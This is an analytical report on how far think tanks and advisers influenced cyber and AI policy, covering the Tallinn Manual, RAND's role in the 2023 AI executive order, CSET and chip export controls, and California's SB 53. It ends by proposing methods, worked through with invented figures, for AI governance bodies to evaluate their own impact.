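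The evaluation is also weak on what would have happened without Hewlett. Informing Change called the gains a cause for celebration whether they came from the initiative's "direct or indirect contributions", but did not consider the possibility that they came from neither. Over the same decade, attacks on companies and governments became more frequent and costly, which gave universities strong reasons to open cyber programmes. One expert who praised Hewlett called the growth of the field "inevitable" and said the foundation had speeded up the field's ability to respond. That is more plausible than the claim that Hewlett created the field. Comparing enrolment at funded and similar unfunded universities would help to test whether Hewlett speeded up the field, although some of the unfunded ones may have copied its grantees.

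Hewlett may also have displaced other funders, since some interviewees thought its large early grants had made other foundations feel unnecessary. If so, another funder would have paid for some of the work Hewlett supported, and Hewlett was partly responsible for the funding gap it left when it departed at the end of 2023. Informing Change could not say whether the think tanks would have enough money to survive.

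### The Tallinn Manual

Legal experts have also tried to influence cyber policy by writing down what they think international law already requires. After cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, NATO set up a cyber defence research centre in Tallinn. The centre invited a group of lawyers, led by the American Michael Schmitt, to work out how the law of war applies to cyber operations. They published the *Tallinn Manual*, with 95 rules, in 2013. A second edition in 2017 had 154 and also covered peacetime operations, which are much more common. Neither edition is official NATO policy. Governments sponsor the centre, so it is only partly a think tank in the sense used here, but the experts wrote in a personal capacity.

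The Tallinn Manual was presented as a restatement of existing law, which makes its influence unusually hard to detect. A government that follows its rule against attacking hospitals by computer may be following the Geneva Conventions instead. The United States had also stated its position on the main questions before the manual appeared. In September 2012, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said that a cyber operation could amount to a use of force and that the law of war applied to such operations. The manual came out six months later and took largely the same position.

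In 2018 Dan Efrony, a former chief lawyer of the Israeli military, and Yuval Shany, a law professor, tested whether states were following the Tallinn Manual. Their article in the *American Journal of International Law*, *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, examined eleven cyber operations that took place after the manual's first edition, and whether the reactions of the governments involved showed that they accepted its rules. Efrony and Shany found that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and that interest in making the law more certain was uneven. States often preferred silence or ambiguity, which left them free to carry out similar operations themselves. For example, Washington blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which Obama called "cyber vandalism", and imposed sanctions, but did not say which rule of international law North Korea had broken.

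Efrony and Shany's study of eleven cyber operations is a better test of the Tallinn Manual's influence than counting citations, because it starts from what governments did. But most of the operations took place before the 2017 edition, so governments could not yet have used its detailed peacetime rules. Legal advice inside governments is also secret, and the study covered only operations that went ahead, so it would have missed any that a military lawyer used the manual to stop.

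Since then, states have begun to publish dated statements of their legal positions, which an evaluator can compare with the Tallinn Manual. The comparison is most useful on questions that existing law had not settled. Rule 4 of the manual's second edition prohibits states from carrying out cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, even if the operations fall short of force or of coercive interference in its affairs. In May 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, denied that such a rule existed. In 2019 the Dutch government endorsed Rule 4 by number. France went further than the manual the same year, treating any cyberattack on French systems by another state as a breach of sovereignty, whereas the manual's experts had disagreed about attacks that do no lasting damage. In 2024 the African Union also took a broad view of sovereignty.

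The Dutch endorsement is the clearest evidence of the manual's influence because it explicitly cites Rule 4. It shows that the manual shaped how the Dutch government expressed its position. It is weaker evidence that the manual changed what the government believed, because the Dutch foreign ministry had sponsored consultations in The Hague at which more than 50 states commented on the draft. Dutch officials may have been endorsing a rule they had helped to shape, as the Air Force sometimes did with RAND's advice.

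Britain's rejection is also evidence of the manual's influence, because Wright addressed its position on sovereignty even though he disagreed with it and had no reason to exaggerate its importance. The manual very probably affected which questions governments felt they had to answer and the terms in which they answered them. It probably had much less effect on what their hackers did. To show a larger effect, an evaluator would need a case in which commanders changed or cancelled an operation after their government's lawyers cited the manual, and governments have strong reasons to keep such cases secret.

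## Claims of influence on AI policy

Some of the largest claims about think tanks' influence on AI policy come from their opponents, although think tanks themselves usually have reason to overstate it. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND that it had apparently played "an outsized role" in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. A RAND spokesperson had earlier said that RAND had only made initial recommendations for some provisions.

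Cruz opposed the order, and two months before a presidential election he stood to gain from claiming that outsiders with links to AI companies had written it. RAND works for the government under both parties, so it would not want to be known for writing one president's most contested technology policy. Because both had something to gain, an evaluator who discounts boasts of influence should also discount accusations and denials.

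### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Section 4 of the order required companies developing the most powerful AI models to give the federal government information about the models' training and the results of their safety tests. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz argued that RAND shaped this section. According to Cruz, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, said days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House with the drafting. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts. Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the signing.

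| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Alstott circulates a proposal to license advanced AI |
| July 2023 | The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies and says it is preparing an executive order |
| 19 September 2023 | Alstott testifies to the Senate subcommittee |
| Late October 2023 | Matheny says RAND has helped with the drafting |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order |
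| December 2023 | Politico reports on RAND's drafts |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order |

The six recommendations are the weakest part of Cruz's case, although they sound the most exact. He cites the testimony and the order together in a footnote without showing which clause matches which recommendation. Even a perfect match could mislead, because if RAND was already helping the White House in September, Alstott may have been publicly recommending what he knew was in the draft. The match would then come from the collaboration that Politico described and would add almost nothing to the evidence of the drafts. Six weeks is also very little time for officials to adopt a witness's ideas and clear them with every agency involved.

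A count of those six recommendations also leaves out the licensing of AI developers, the proposal RAND's staff had pressed hardest. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 article in Politico, describes an email from Alstott with a detailed licensing plan attached. He said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said the plan was not yet final. Matheny also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. The order fell well short of what RAND's experts wanted, since it required companies to report but not to get a licence.

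The White House had announced two months before the testimony that it was preparing an order, and the companies had already promised to test their models and share information about risks. An order of some kind was therefore nearly certain, so RAND can have added very little to the chance of one. RAND's most plausible influence was on the bigger change, from voluntary promises to compulsory reporting. But other advisers and the companies were talking to the same officials. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, so former colleagues may have asked them to write up something the officials had already chosen.

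RAND very probably contributed to the wording of section 4, since its chief executive and its spokesperson both acknowledged some role. It is unclear whether reporting would have stayed voluntary without RAND. The White House's dated drafts could answer this, particularly if they show who first proposed making the reports compulsory.

The order lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department began turning parts of it into regulations, and *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch 2024) covers an early proposal for cloud companies to monitor customers and report large training runs. In April 2024 two RAND researchers warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Congress had done that for the National Cyber Director. An estimate of the value of RAND's work on the order should count only the months it was in force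 and the provisions that agencies carried out.

### CSET and the chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes American export controls, stopped American companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China. The same package also restricted chip design software, the machines that make advanced chips, and the parts for those machines, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*.

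The think tank most often credited is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny founded it in 2019 with money almost entirely from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. CSET's researchers began writing about chip exports in 2020, and in September of that year Matheny urged Congress to seek joint controls with allies on chip-making equipment.

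CSET itself has claimed very little influence on the chip export controls. In its letter to supporters for 2022, it wrote that it had "actively contributed to export control discussions" that year. Elsewhere in the letter it made bolder claims, calling the CHIPS and Science Act a major milestone in its four-year effort and reporting that the Federal Communications Commission had cited one of its papers when banning sales of certain foreign equipment. The citation is easy to check but CSET's role in the chip controls is not, which seems to be why it described that role more cautiously.

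CSET's publications match some parts of the October 2022 rule better than others. Its early work concentrated on chipmaking equipment, because China could not make advanced chips without machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. In a 2020 paper, two CSET researchers argued that controlling this equipment would keep China dependent on imported chips, which democracies could then withhold from particular users. The rule restricted the equipment, but it also cut off every buyer in China from the best AI chips, and the United States imposed it alone. In July 2022, CSET had reminded policymakers that acting alone on satellite exports had damaged American competitiveness. A government following CSET's most recent advice would probably have reached a deal with the Dutch and the Japanese first.

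CSET's former staff link it more strongly to the chip controls. Matheny served in senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on documents showing that he brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI, to help with AI policy. The news site Semafor called Buchanan one of the "key architects" of the controls. Saif Khan, who had written much of CSET's work on chips, joined the National Security Council in 2021. CSET also placed four researchers in government fellowships in 2022, at agencies that included Commerce, though its letter doesn't connect them with the controls.

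The government had other reasons to act, some older than CSET. In 2015 the Obama administration blocked Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, but the university bought them through shell companies and used them to build new supercomputers. CSIS argues that officials gave up on separating military from civilian buyers because that approach had failed, and because China's policy was to share commercial technology with its armed forces. The Trump administration had already used a similar rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, to stop foreign factories from making its chips.

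Three weeks later, Alan Estevez, the official responsible for the rule, explained it at an event at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. In the CNAS transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he described the rule as part of a review of China policy that he had announced to Congress in July, and insisted that the motive was purely national security. An official defending a new rule has reason to say that, but Estevez had spent decades at the Pentagon and plausibly needed no think tank to persuade him.

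The transcript also shows why access is weak evidence of influence. Estevez said he had called his CNAS host before taking the job, because the host had written that BIS was the most important agency nobody had heard of. Later, an analyst from the Carnegie Endowment asked whether the harm to China's economy was out of proportion to the military benefit. Estevez acknowledged the analyst's article on the subject and said that letting an adversary use American technology went against his instincts. Both think tanks could report that a senior official knew their work, but he had read Carnegie's and disagreed with it.

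Some restriction on advanced chips was likely by 2022 regardless of who worked in the White House. CSET's former staff very probably affected the design of the rule, especially its effort to close off several parts of the supply chain at once. CSET's publications had at most an even chance of making a difference beyond that, because the people best placed to use them had written them. That estimate would rise a good deal if a CSET paper proposed the rule's unusual test, which combined a chip's processing speed with how fast it exchanges data with other chips, before the government wrote its first draft.

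### The 2026 rule on remote access

The 2022 rule covered chips shipped to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The US government restricted these rentals in November 2026. Three and a half years earlier, CSET and CNAS had jointly published posts on this problem, subtitled "Options for U.S. Policymakers". Either think tank could easily present the 2026 restriction in an annual report as the adoption of one of those options.

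The posts do not support that claim. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, which CNAS also published on 16 May 2023, did not recommend controlling access for China as a whole and described such a control as unworkable and possibly harmful. Export Compliance Daily's *Researchers Caution Against Restricting Chinese Access to Cloud Computing Services* (2023) reported the post that way at the time. A second post in June was more open to controls aimed at Chinese military, security and intelligence users.

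| | CSET and CNAS posts, 2023 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position on China as a whole | Against restricting access | Restricts access above a set amount of computing power |
| Legal route | Limit what American people and companies may do to help | Require a licence for chips going to data centres that serve restricted customers |
| Customers covered | Users in China, or particular military and security users | Companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes |
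| Checks on customers | Necessary for any control to work | Data centres must identify their end users |

The most telling difference between the 2023 posts and the rule is the legal power each relied on. BIS treated cloud computing as a service, but its controls applied to goods, software and technology. The researchers therefore concluded that BIS could only use its power over "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule instead controls the end use of the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. The 2023 posts had rejected end-use controls as unable to cover cloud services, so the drafters did not get this design from the posts.

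The researchers' recommendation that cloud companies identify their customers does match government policy, but the idea was already common and any workable control would need it.

CSET repeated its advice in *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, its formal response to an October 2023 update of the chip controls. It argued that few Chinese companies were likely to be seeking controlled chips through American cloud providers while the gap in computing power was small, and that a ban would push customers towards foreign suppliers. This was a judgement about conditions in 2023, and CSET had warned in its first post that demand might grow if the gap widened. Foreseeing the problem doesn't mean CSET helped cause the solution, though it may be a reason to take its future advice seriously.

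Other advisers have a better claim to influence. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and Janet Egan, then a student at Harvard, responded to the same update in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* (2023). They argued that the government could control cloud access more precisely than physical exports, and urged it to use that advantage. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to give BIS clear authority over remote access, which the House passed in January 2026. Another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate widen its version. The government issued the rule before any such bill became law, so advice on the bill's wording cannot explain the rule's text.

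A scandal probably explains much of the timing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip company Nvidia the week before. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly on Megaspeed.

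A restriction was likely even without the scandal. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, May 2026) had argued that Washington would eventually have to restrict cloud access if it kept limiting China's access to advanced AI. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described officials as finishing a rule that people had expected for some time. The scandal therefore probably brought the rule forward by some months and may have made it stricter.

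It is unclear which officials a successful adviser would have had to persuade. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The Commerce Department, which was in a public quarrel with the Treasury, may have wanted to distance itself from the text. If the announcement is accurate, a think tank that spent years briefing BIS may have briefed the wrong officials. The earlier Commerce draft, if there was one, would show how much the Treasury changed.

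The 2023 posts almost certainly did not lead to the rule. They may have helped delay it, since officials who doubted their legal powers could cite researchers who agreed. Nobody seems to have claimed credit for a delay, though, and BIS's long-held position on cloud services explains the delay well enough.

### People rather than papers

Counts of publications, citations and testimony would miss most of the influence that Matheny, Buchanan and Khan had in government. Some funders directly support placing specialists in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, pays specialists in AI and biosecurity to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

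More than a dozen Horizon fellows were working on AI by October 2023, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, had one who came directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

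The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets outside organizations lend staff to the government. It also covered Buchanan, and the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary.

Critics object to the money, the secrecy and the content of the advice. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, thought paying fellows through Horizon hid where they came from. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign policy staff through a separate foundation.

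Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to afford it, and that concern about human extinction was drawing attention away from harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's earlier AI Bill of Rights, added that Congress has a short attention span for technology and may legislate only once. Cruz, from the right, similarly accused large AI companies of pursuing "their own anti-competitive agenda" through people inside the administration.

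Defenders answer most of these points. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said it does not pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about AI or choose which offices fellows join. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said many of its grantees do not share its concerns about catastrophe. He said the 2017 grant supported safety research and brought no shares in return, and argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to give away any return from Anthropic. The host offices said senators and senior aides made the decisions. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also said Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Zwetsloot would prefer the government to have enough permanent experts to stand up to corporate lobbyists,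 and critics agree it has too few.

Horizon said in an August 2022 recruitment document that its programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing a range of views. This weakens the claim that beliefs played no part, at least at the start. The charge that chip controls were a favour to Anthropic cannot explain the origin of the idea, because Matheny was urging controls on chip-making equipment in 2020, before the company existed. Anthropic's interests could still have strengthened support for the controls later. Cruz's description of Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies" is wrong, because its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

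The companies also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023, arguing that it looked like picking winners. This disagreement is hard to reconcile with a single industry plan, although the critics' worry about undisclosed interests applies even without one.

The presence of fellows in an office is weak evidence of what they changed, because an office that wants to lead on AI is more likely to ask for an AI specialist. ORS Impact had the same problem with the congressional fellows MacArthur funded. A better study would compare offices that asked for a Horizon fellow and got one with offices that asked and did not. It should also count proposals that Congress has not passed, such as the Blumenthal licensing plan.

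The gains at each step multiply, as they did for the Carnegie grant behind the Nunn-Lugar report. In a hypothetical example, a fellowship raises the chance that an office has an AI specialist from 40 to 90 per cent, and a specialist raises the chance that the office gets a particular clause into law from 10 to 20 per cent. The fellowship then raises the clause's chance of becoming law by 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percentage points. Across 15 offices that each want a different clause, the fellowships would add less than one clause on average. That could still be good value for $3 million if the clause mattered, but it would not mean the fellowships had taken over Washington.

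Publishing who pays each fellow and what the fellow works on would address some of the critics' objections without ending the programme. It would also give evaluators records they lack.

### California's SB 53

California offers a better-documented case, because the state publishes every amended version of a bill with its date. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to make AI developers prevent catastrophic harm. On the same day he asked a group of academics to advise him on regulation. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published a draft report in March 2025 and a final one in June. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025, and Newsom's office said the law built on the report.

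| SB 53 | Working group's report | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks | Recommended more transparency about safety | SB 1047 required written safety plans, and leading companies had promised them in 2024 |
| Developers report critical safety incidents to the state | Recommended a reporting system | SB 1047 had one |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Recommended | SB 1047, and SB 53 itself before the draft report |
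| A public computing cluster, CalCompute | Not a main recommendation | SB 1047 |
| No compulsory outside audits | Favoured outside assessment | SB 1047 required audits, as did a version of SB 53 from July 2025 |

Almost everything in the law that matches the report was already in the bill Newsom had vetoed. Most of the ideas therefore did not come from the group, and its members did not claim otherwise. They wrote that the report neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. Where the report went further than legislators wanted, as on outside assessment, the final law did not follow it.

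The report may have influenced Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 more than it influenced the bill's text. Wiener needed to avoid a second veto, and the safest way was to tie his bill to advice that Newsom had commissioned. He added the rules on transparency and incident reports in July, three weeks after the final report, and presented them as following from it. This is tactical use of research in Weiss's sense, but it could still have changed the outcome if it gave Newsom a reason to sign. SB 53 also left out the parts of SB 1047 that companies had fought hardest, including liability for catastrophic harm and the power to shut a model down. After the first veto, Wiener would probably have made those cuts even without the report.

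A reasonable guess is that Newsom was 40 to 70 per cent likely to sign a narrow transparency law in 2025 without the working group. If so, the report raised that probability by at most 30 to 60 percentage points, and some of the increase would be due to other events that year. The report probably contributed to the law's passing. Newsom's correspondence on the bill would help show whether he relied on the report or had already decided to sign something.

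Advocacy groups have a separate claim to influence. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that promote it and often help write it. The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, so they can show that their proposals predate the working group. They benefit from the credit because funders of advocacy like to see laws passed. But Wiener was already committed to the subject and might have found other help. The sponsors' best claim is that they and his office together kept the proposals alive after the veto.

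Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, five days before the legislature passed it. That was too late to have shaped most of the text, but it let supporters say that a leading developer could accept the rules. Anthropic already published a safety framework of the kind the law requires, so compliance would require little change from it, while its competitors would have to publish frameworks too. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to accept companies that met federal or European standards. The final law allows the state to recognise equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents, which is part of what OpenAI wanted. Comparing versions of the bill from before and after the letter would show whether the clause was already there.

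## How an AI governance organisation can judge its own work

Several questions about influence on AI policy, such as whether RAND helped turn voluntary reporting into compulsory reporting, depend on what officials were planning before they took advice. An organisation can judge its own work much better if it records evidence of those plans as it works.

The system has to be small, because staff tend to ignore large ones. Kareem Makhlouf came from the World Bank and the European Commission to co-found the New Lines Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Washington. In On Think Tanks' *The drive to impact starts downstream* (2026), he writes that the institute copied the Bank's planning method, with templates, guidelines and training materials, but "no one came." The institute then waited for its staff to settle into their own habits and designed a simpler approach around them.

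### A procedure for one year

Suppose an institute of eight people wants a ministry to make AI developers report serious incidents. It first writes a theory of change, which is easiest to do by working backwards from the goal. Todd Moss, who founded the Energy for Growth Hub, a think tank that works on electricity in poor countries, describes this method in *What is Think Tank impact?* He starts with the final goal, picks a specific problem standing in the way, looks for a rule or programme that would solve it, and works out who would have to act. He plans papers and meetings only after that. He also warns that a rigid plan becomes useless almost at once, so two pages are probably enough.

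The institute then chooses one indicator for each link in the chain.

| Link | What the institute expects (invented) | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A four-page draft rule | The date officials receive it |
| Attention | The ministry's AI team takes it seriously | Officials ask for a second meeting |
| Decision | The ministry adds a duty to report incidents | The duty is absent from the last draft before the briefing and present in a later one |
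| Implementation | The ministry sets up an office to receive reports | Staff in post a year after the rule |
| Effect | Officials learn of dangerous failures sooner | Days between an incident and the first official response |

Adding more indicators would take time and could mislead. Moss points out that one five-minute call requested by the White House can matter more than ten appearances before a congressional subcommittee.

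Also in January, the institute lists three to five decisions it hopes to affect. For each, it writes down a deadline, the chance that the government will take the decision by then without the institute's help, and the reasons for that estimate. Some funders already do something similar. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reports that Open Philanthropy staff record and track predictions about the main outcomes of their grants.

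An institute can't check its forecasts of what a government would do without its involvement if it then gets involved. But it can test its judgement by also forecasting similar decisions that it will leave alone. Suppose it gives ten of these a 20 per cent chance each, and five happen. If the forecasts were sound and the decisions independent, five or more would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. The institute has probably underestimated how often governments act without its help, and so overestimated its own influence. However, one scandal can push several decisions through together, so the result is only a warning and doesn't show exactly how much to adjust the other forecasts.

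During the year, staff log each briefing on the day it happens, recording the date, the offices represented, the draft they handed over and anything officials said about their existing plans. Entries that suggest the organisation had little influence are often the most useful. For example, if an official mentions in March that the ministry already has a reporting clause, that remark will be better evidence in December of whether the briefing led to the clause than any number of thank-you letters.

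In the autumn, an outsider interviews six to eight officials. The institute should not choose all of them, and at least two should have opposed or ignored its proposal. The interviewer should report to the board, since the staff who ran the project want a good result. After renewing its support for the Center for Global Development in 2019, Open Philanthropy gave the think tank $100,000 over two years to study both its past policy victories and ideas that had not yet yielded results. A small organisation could spend far less, but it should also study ideas that did not lead to results.

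Two people then independently grade each claim, using phrases such as "about an even chance" and "very probably", and write the strongest rival explanation beside each grade. If they disagree, they record both grades.

The institute should also list proposals that failed, decisions that a later government reversed, and harms. Harms are especially important in AI policy because people often disagree about whether a goal is good. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* noted that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe or might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. It showed how this uncertainty affects a grant's value using the example of a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise no effect. The expected benefit was 40 units, at $25,000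 each. Adding a 20 per cent chance of 100 units of harm would halve the expected benefit and double the cost per unit.

In December the institute decides which projects to stop. One year is too short to judge slow work. Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to the Center for Global Development based largely on its earlier decision, because it considered three years too short to change its view, according to its *Center for Global Development — General Support (2019)*. But a year is long enough to learn that no official wanted a second meeting, or that the ministry was going to act anyway. The institute should write down in January which findings would end a project, because by December someone's job may depend on the decision.

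### A $3 million portfolio

A funder can combine graded claims into a rough measure of value. Suppose it gave $1 million to each of three projects, and the government adopted the rule each project promoted. A scorecard would show three wins out of three.

The funder could instead estimate the chance that each project made a difference, how many years it brought the rule forward if it did, and the chance that the rule will last through those years. Multiplying the three gives rule-years. A rule-year is one year in which a country has a rule in force that it would otherwise have lacked.

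| Project (all figures invented) | Chance it made a difference | Years brought forward | Chance of lasting | Rule-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: incident reporting rule | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| B: executive order on testing | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C: export rule that officials already wanted | 0.05 | 3 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | | 0.91 |

The portfolio cost $3 million and produced 0.91 rule-years, or about $3.3 million per rule-year. Project A's 0.56 comes from the invented example of process tracing. Project B loses half its value because a new president could revoke the order.

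The answer is sensitive to the guesses. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Changed guess | Rule-years | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | $3.3 million |
| A brought its rule forward by three years | 2.03 | $1.5 million |
| A brought its rule forward by three months | 0.49 | $6.1 million |
| A's chance of making a difference was 0.38 | 0.73 | $4.1 million |
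| C's chance of making a difference was 0.2 | 1.36 | $2.2 million |
| B's rule did as much harm as the funder had expected good | 0.51 | $5.9 million |

The estimated cost varies fourfold depending on the timing of project A, so the funder would learn most from whoever kept that ministry's timetable. The calculation is most useful for identifying what to find out in this way, because $3.3 million is an estimate and shouldn't be quoted as a measurement.

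The total also has to include failures. If the funder spent another $2 million on two projects whose rules never passed, the average cost was about $5.5 million per rule-year. The measure also counts a year of a trivial rule the same as a year of a vital one. Project C cost the most per rule-year, at $6.7 million, but it would be the best value if its rule mattered ten times as much as the others.

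### What AI governance bodies report

None of the AI governance organisations whose recent reports appear below published estimates like these. They mostly report outputs, access and the careers of people they trained.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, which spent $11.9 million in 2025. GovAI describes its mission as helping decision-makers and does not claim credit for any particular law or rule. The report's most useful figure is that about 60 per cent of the people who complete GovAI's fellowships are in longer-term AI governance jobs a year later. But GovAI had 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 fellows, and people chosen from so many applicants would often have found such jobs anyway. GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers, and adding the finalists it narrowly rejected would show much better what the fellowship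 changes.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *2025 Year in Review* also reports measures of scale, including more than 40 media features and 29 fellows chosen from over 5,600 applicants. These figures show that many people want to work on AI policy and that journalists want to write about it, but both would probably be true without the institute.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) comes closer to a testable claim in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In April 2025 it submitted comments recommending "substantive changes" to the draft report of the California working group that advised Governor Newsom, and it was "satisfied with" the final version in June. The group may have adopted LawAI's advice, or it may have already planned the changes. The draft, the comments and the final report are public, so an outsider could compare them in an afternoon.

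ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, says in its *2025 Impact report* that it briefed over 200 parliamentarians, that it "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords, and that its work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The claim about the debates is easy to test because the peers who secured them can say why they did so, but a debate is not a decision in the sense used here.

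In its *2025 Impact Report*, the Australian non-profit Gradient Institute says that it "shaped" 80 per cent of the Australian government's AI guides for industry. According to a footnote, the figure covers one department's guides from 2019 to 2025 and counts those "co-written or influenced" by Gradient, so it combines guides Gradient helped to write with guides it only affected in some way. Gradient almost certainly affected the content of the guidance issued in October 2025, because the government hired it in July to help develop that guidance, and some of the templates grew out of its earlier work with charities. The decision to issue guidance was the government's, since it did the hiring.

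Gradient's claim about Australia's AI Safety Institute is weaker. Gradient had argued for such a body since July 2023, and the government announced one with a similar scope in November 2025. Gradient shares the credit with others but does not discuss rival explanations. Britain had announced its own institute in 2023, and Australia was already contributing to international work on AI safety, so officials had other reasons to want one.

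GovAI, LawAI and Gradient also list their work on the European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A GovAI researcher was a vice-chair of the drafting, LawAI's director gave legal advice on the safety chapter, and Gradient's staff joined two working groups. All three accounts can be true, but a funder who supported all three and added up their results would count the same Code three times. The vice-chair has the strongest claim to have influenced the text, because he helped to write it.

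The Energy for Growth Hub has a better format. It publishes short stories that each explain what changed, why that should help and who else was involved. It reserves its biggest stories for cases in which "other powerful people use our work" to change policy. Three of its five examples are government decisions: Congress's creation of a development finance agency, that agency's removal of a ban on nuclear projects, and Ghana's public register of power contracts. The Hub names its allies on the nuclear ban. The stories don't estimate what would have happened anyway, and none of them covers a failure. An AI governance body could adopt the format and add two sentences to each story, one on what officials had already planned and one on the strongest alternative explanation for the change.

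### What funders check

The best published example of a funder testing a think tank's claims is nearly eleven years old. Before giving the Center for Global Development $3 million in 2016, Open Philanthropy examined five of the Center's largest claimed successes. In *Center for Global Development — General Support 2016*, it assessed how far the Center caused each decision and how much good the decision did.

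Open Philanthropy was often more confident that the Center had influenced a decision than that the decision had done much good. It thought the Center had clearly influenced the US government's decision in 2008 to let Japan re-export its stockpiled rice. The Center claimed that this burst a price bubble, but Open Philanthropy thought it had shortened the worst of the bubble by a few weeks at most. Open Philanthropy was also confident that donors would not have promised $1.5 billion for a pneumonia vaccine without the Center's design, but it could not say whether the money was well spent, since companies might soon have made the vaccine anyway.

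Open Philanthropy concluded that the Center had produced at least ten times as much value as the roughly $150 million it had spent in 15 years. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that, without the Center, a deal similar to the one that cut Nigeria's debt would have come five years later. On that assumption, Open Philanthropy put the gain from the deal at about $1.5 billion, which is ten times the Center's spending by itself. If a similar deal would have come only one year later, the same method gives about $0.3 billion, or twice the spending. Another case would then have to make up the difference, and the rice decision could not easily do so because producers lost what consumers saved.

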